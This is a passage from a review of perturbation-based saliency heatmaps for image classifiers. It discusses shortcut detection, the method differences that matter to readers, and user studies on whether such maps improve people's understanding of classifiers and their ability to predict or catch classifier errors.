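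Achara and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They also weakened the suspected regions when running the network, which reduced the disadvantage of the worst-served group. This is better evidence that the regions matter, because it changes the input. The user must still suspect a particular attribute and have labels for it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) extends such maps to datasets with several shortcuts by sorting images into groups and examining a map for each.

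Differences between heatmaps can also raise a false alarm. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three networks that diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The correlation between networks was above 0.99 for their predictions but below 0.26 for their LIME maps, and the paper concludes that the networks used completely different parts of the scans.

Some of that disagreement may come from LIME itself, because its maps change with the random seed. Running LIME twice on each lung network, with different seeds, would show how much the seed alone changes the maps.

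## Do people understand a model better with these heatmaps?

Even a faithful heatmap exposes a shortcut only if the viewer draws the right conclusion from it. User studies measure whether people like a map, feel they understand the classifier, or do better at a task, such as predicting its output or catching its errors. These results often differ. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, notes that in earlier studies heatmaps often raised people's trust in the AI without improving how well people and AI worked together. Müller's own review of 68 user studies covers only performance. Some maps improved it, but quite often they made no difference or even harmed it.

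### What a reader needs to know

Xie and colleagues warn that practitioners can interpret the same heatmap differently, especially if they don't know which method produced it. Heatmaps from the three methods compared here need to be read differently.

| Map | What a marked region means | Why an unmarked region may still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Covering this region lowered the class probability | Another region provides the same evidence, or the square was too small |
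| Prediction difference analysis | Red: the class became less probable without this patch. Blue: it became more probable | The fill restored the evidence, or another region provides it |
| Meaningful perturbation | The region belongs to one deletion that was enough to lower the class probability | A different deletion might have worked too |

Blue can mislead a reader who mixes up the methods. In Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion maps it marks the regions that the classification depends on most, but in prediction difference analysis it marks evidence against the class. The maps also need a colour scale, because if software stretches each one to its own maximum, a drop of 0.02 in one can look as strong as a drop of 0.6 in another.

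A reader must also know which class the map explains. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* separates "Why husky?" from "Why dog?", and a map that explains "dog" may not show what distinguishes a husky from other breeds.

Masks are hard to describe to people who don't know the method. Extremal perturbations, for example, are masks that preserve a fixed share of the image. A separate search finds a region of that size that keeps the class score high, and another region might do so equally well. Shen and Huang (2020) showed people these masks in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, but told them that the algorithm had chosen the most important 20 per cent of the image and paid less attention to the rest.

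### Maps that people prefer

In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to improve occlusion, RISE and LIME by giving less weight to the classifier's output for out-of-distribution images. They trained a second network to estimate how much each altered image resembles the training data. This estimate, the inlier score $s_j$, is 1 for the original photograph and 0 for a completely grey image. Other images get a score in between, depending on how well their features match the closest class.

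For occlusion, the score of square $j$ becomes

$$f_c(x) - s_j\, f_c(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the photograph with that square covered. Each pixel then gets the sum of the scores of all the squares that cover it.

The correction can give a region a positive score even if covering it has no effect on the classifier. Suppose the class probability is 0.9 with or without the square. Ordinary occlusion gives the region a score of 0. If the covered image has an inlier score of 0.8, the corrected score is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18.

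The corrected map may reveal evidence that ordinary occlusion misses because the evidence appears more than once in the image. In a photograph labelled "unicycle" with several targets, the corrected map marked all of them, while the ordinary map marked only one. But the second network may also add objects to the map that it recognises but the classifier doesn't use.

Qiu and colleagues recruited 39 adults to find out which maps people preferred. For each of the three methods, they randomly chose ten images where the original and corrected maps visibly differed. Participants saw the photograph between the two maps, whose positions were random, and answered ten questions by choosing one of the maps. The questions included which map highlighted more accurate details and which helped them understand the AI system more.

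Participants chose the corrected occlusion maps significantly more often on every measure:

| Measure | $t(38)$ | Effect size $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | 11.92 | 1.91 |
| Satisfaction | 11.88 | 1.90 |
| Curiosity and attention | 7.16 | 1.15 |
| Trust | 12.56 | 2.01 |
| Understanding | 10.59 | 1.70 |

The $t$ value is the average difference divided by its standard error, and 38 is the number of participants minus one. The large values show that participants consistently preferred the corrected maps. The "understanding" row also records a preference. Participants did not have to predict the classifier's output or find a mistake, so the values do not measure how much they learned about it.

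The results for RISE were similar, with a $t$ value of 14.78 for explanation goodness. The preference for corrected LIME maps was weaker, with a $t$ value of 3.04. The test measures agreement between people on ten chosen images per method, so it is weaker evidence about other images, especially those where the two maps look alike.

Participants also couldn't check which details the classifier had used, so they may have chosen the map that fitted the object better. On larger sets of images, the corrected occlusion maps had worse ordinary deletion scores in three of four comparisons. People can therefore prefer a correction that doesn't consistently make the maps more faithful.

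Participants in some recent studies made similar judgements. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people first tried to name an object from the part of the image that a heatmap left visible, then chose the clearest and most accurate map.

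Asking people to name the object in a heatmap tests whether they can recognise it, not whether they understand the classifier. If a classifier identifies wolves by the snow around them, a faithful heatmap might leave only the snow visible, and nobody could name the animal from that.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which of two objects in a photograph a heatmap was explaining. This task tests whether the map points clearly to one object, but a map that correctly showed the model's reliance on the background would score poorly.

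### Feeling that one understands

People's sense of understanding can be a poor guide to what they have learned. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted time series into two classes. They used time series instead of photographs so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge of the objects. They made the heatmaps themselves, so that each overlapped 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent with the part of the series that determined the class.

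Each participant saw maps of one quality. They made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 more without. Accuracy was lower with 70 or 55 per cent overlap than with fully correct maps, but it was no lower at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct maps, only some participants predicted well above chance.

Participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, so people with worse maps couldn't judge from their own impression whether they had understood the AI. Some participants also predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. A prediction task is therefore better evidence of understanding than a rating, but it doesn't fully show that someone knows the rule.

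An earlier experiment, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), found a similar problem with confidence. It asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. They answered correctly 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Predicting the classifier's output

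*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) provides the most useful task-based evidence on occlusion, from experiments with 1,150 people. Participants saw images with a classifier's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's output for new images without heatmaps, so they had to apply what they had learned. There were three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images.

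One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier, to check whether having any map simply made people pay more attention. Each participant belonged to only one group and worked on one of three problems:

- predicting a biased classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background
- learning how a classifier separates two plant families by their leaves
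- understanding the mistakes of an ImageNet classifier on kit foxes and red foxes

The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, combined over the three rounds.

| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |

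On the husky problem, people who had seen occlusion maps predicted the model's output correctly about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those without maps, a statistically significant gain. On leaves, the gain from occlusion maps was smaller and not significant, although SmoothGrad and two other gradient methods did help significantly. No method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when people need to know what the classifier uses in a region as well as where the region is. Most people can name the feature when a map highlights snow, but a map that highlights a fox's ear doesn't show whether the classifier uses the ear's shape, size or colour. In line with this, the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The maps' computed faithfulness did not predict their usefulness.

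Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar limit for layer-wise relevance propagation. Its maps helped people notice some features that the network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting the network's output for new images.

Shen and Huang tested whether people could guess a classifier's mistakes. Participants saw a misclassified photograph and its correct label, then chose the classifier's wrong answer from five options. Some also saw three extremal perturbation masks, a Grad-CAM map and a SmoothGrad map.

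The maps lowered accuracy from 81 to 73 per cent in the first experiment. In the second, one group of people saw the photographs with maps and another saw the same photographs without them. Accuracy was 73 per cent without maps and 63 per cent with them. The drop was especially large when the classifier seemed to have relied on the surroundings, as when it labelled a bathroom with no curtain "shower curtain". The second experiment had only 18 such photographs, and accuracy on these was 59 per cent without maps and 41 per cent with maps.

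One possible reason is that four of the five options were random ImageNet classes, so people could often find the answer by common sense. Someone who sees a bathroom may pick "shower curtain" without any maps, and five of them may only be a distraction. Because participants saw all the maps together, the experiment can't show whether the masks caused the harm.

### Catching errors

Users must often decide whether to accept a model's prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested how well 320 people from the general public make this decision. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's answer and its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. Some also saw either a heatmap or the three training images of the predicted class that most resembled the photograph.

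| What participants saw besides the answer and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly on ImageNet. On dog breeds, people shown extremal perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people shown no heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heatmaps often highlight a large part of a dog's body without showing which feature matters, much like the ear problem with the foxes.

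Two thirds of the test images were misclassified, including adversarial examples, so anything that made people more willing to accept the classifier's answer would have lowered their scores. The harm should be smaller in ordinary use, where most of the classifier's answers are right. The researchers therefore also weighted the results for unaltered photographs by how often each type of case occurs.

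With this weighting, people with any of the three kinds of heatmap were about 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than an automatic confidence cut-off. People who saw only the confidence gained 4 points. But the heatmap made without the classifier helped too, so at least some of the benefit did not come from information about how the classifier worked. On dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic cut-off.

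In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 participants. They tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to produce their own explanations, but no perturbation method. When shown Grad-CAM maps for bird species, participants believed 72 per cent of the correct predictions and 67 per cent of the incorrect ones.

In a second task, participants saw a heatmap for each of four unnamed bird classes and had to pick the correct class. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71 per cent of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26 per cent when it was wrong, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When they were asked to pick the classifier's prediction instead, they succeeded 54 per cent of the time when that prediction was wrong. So when the classifier was wrong, the maps helped participants somewhat to identify its prediction but hardly helped them identify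 the bird.

Participants rated their understanding of the methods at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. They still valued explanations. On average, they would choose a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

### Clinicians and other specialists

There is much less evidence about specialists. Only six of the 68 studies in Müller's review tested experts in the subject of the images, and six used medical images. Grad-CAM appeared in more than half of the studies. LIME was the only perturbation method that appeared in seven or more studies.

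The review suggests a risk for clinicians. Heatmaps usually helped people judge an image only if the AI was right, and judge the AI only if it was wrong. A doctor who uses a classifier to look for a tumour is judging the image. If the pattern holds for doctors, heatmaps would help them least when the classifier makes a mistake.

Expertise in the subject may offer some protection against incorrect explanations. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which such explanations made people, particularly non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Knowing how heatmaps work may be less useful. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps correctly judged 68 per cent of the answers, compared with 77 per cent for the six who saw similar training images, but these groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

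### The three methods with users

None of these experiments compares occlusion, prediction difference analysis and meaningful perturbation. Colin and colleagues tested occlusion, and two other studies tested extremal perturbations rather than the original meaningful perturbation. The studies also gave people different tasks, so their results can't rank occlusion against masks. They neither support nor refute the survey's claim that practitioners find meaningful perturbation easier to interpret.

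Colin and colleagues' procedure could test whether these heatmaps help people understand a model. Three groups would learn about the same classifier, each from a different kind of map with instructions on how to read it, and a fourth group would see no maps. The test should include a classifier that needs only one of two features to produce its output, because an occlusion map could then be blank, while a deletion mask could lead people to think that the classifier needs both. Asking people to predict the output when only one feature is visible would show which map misleads them more.
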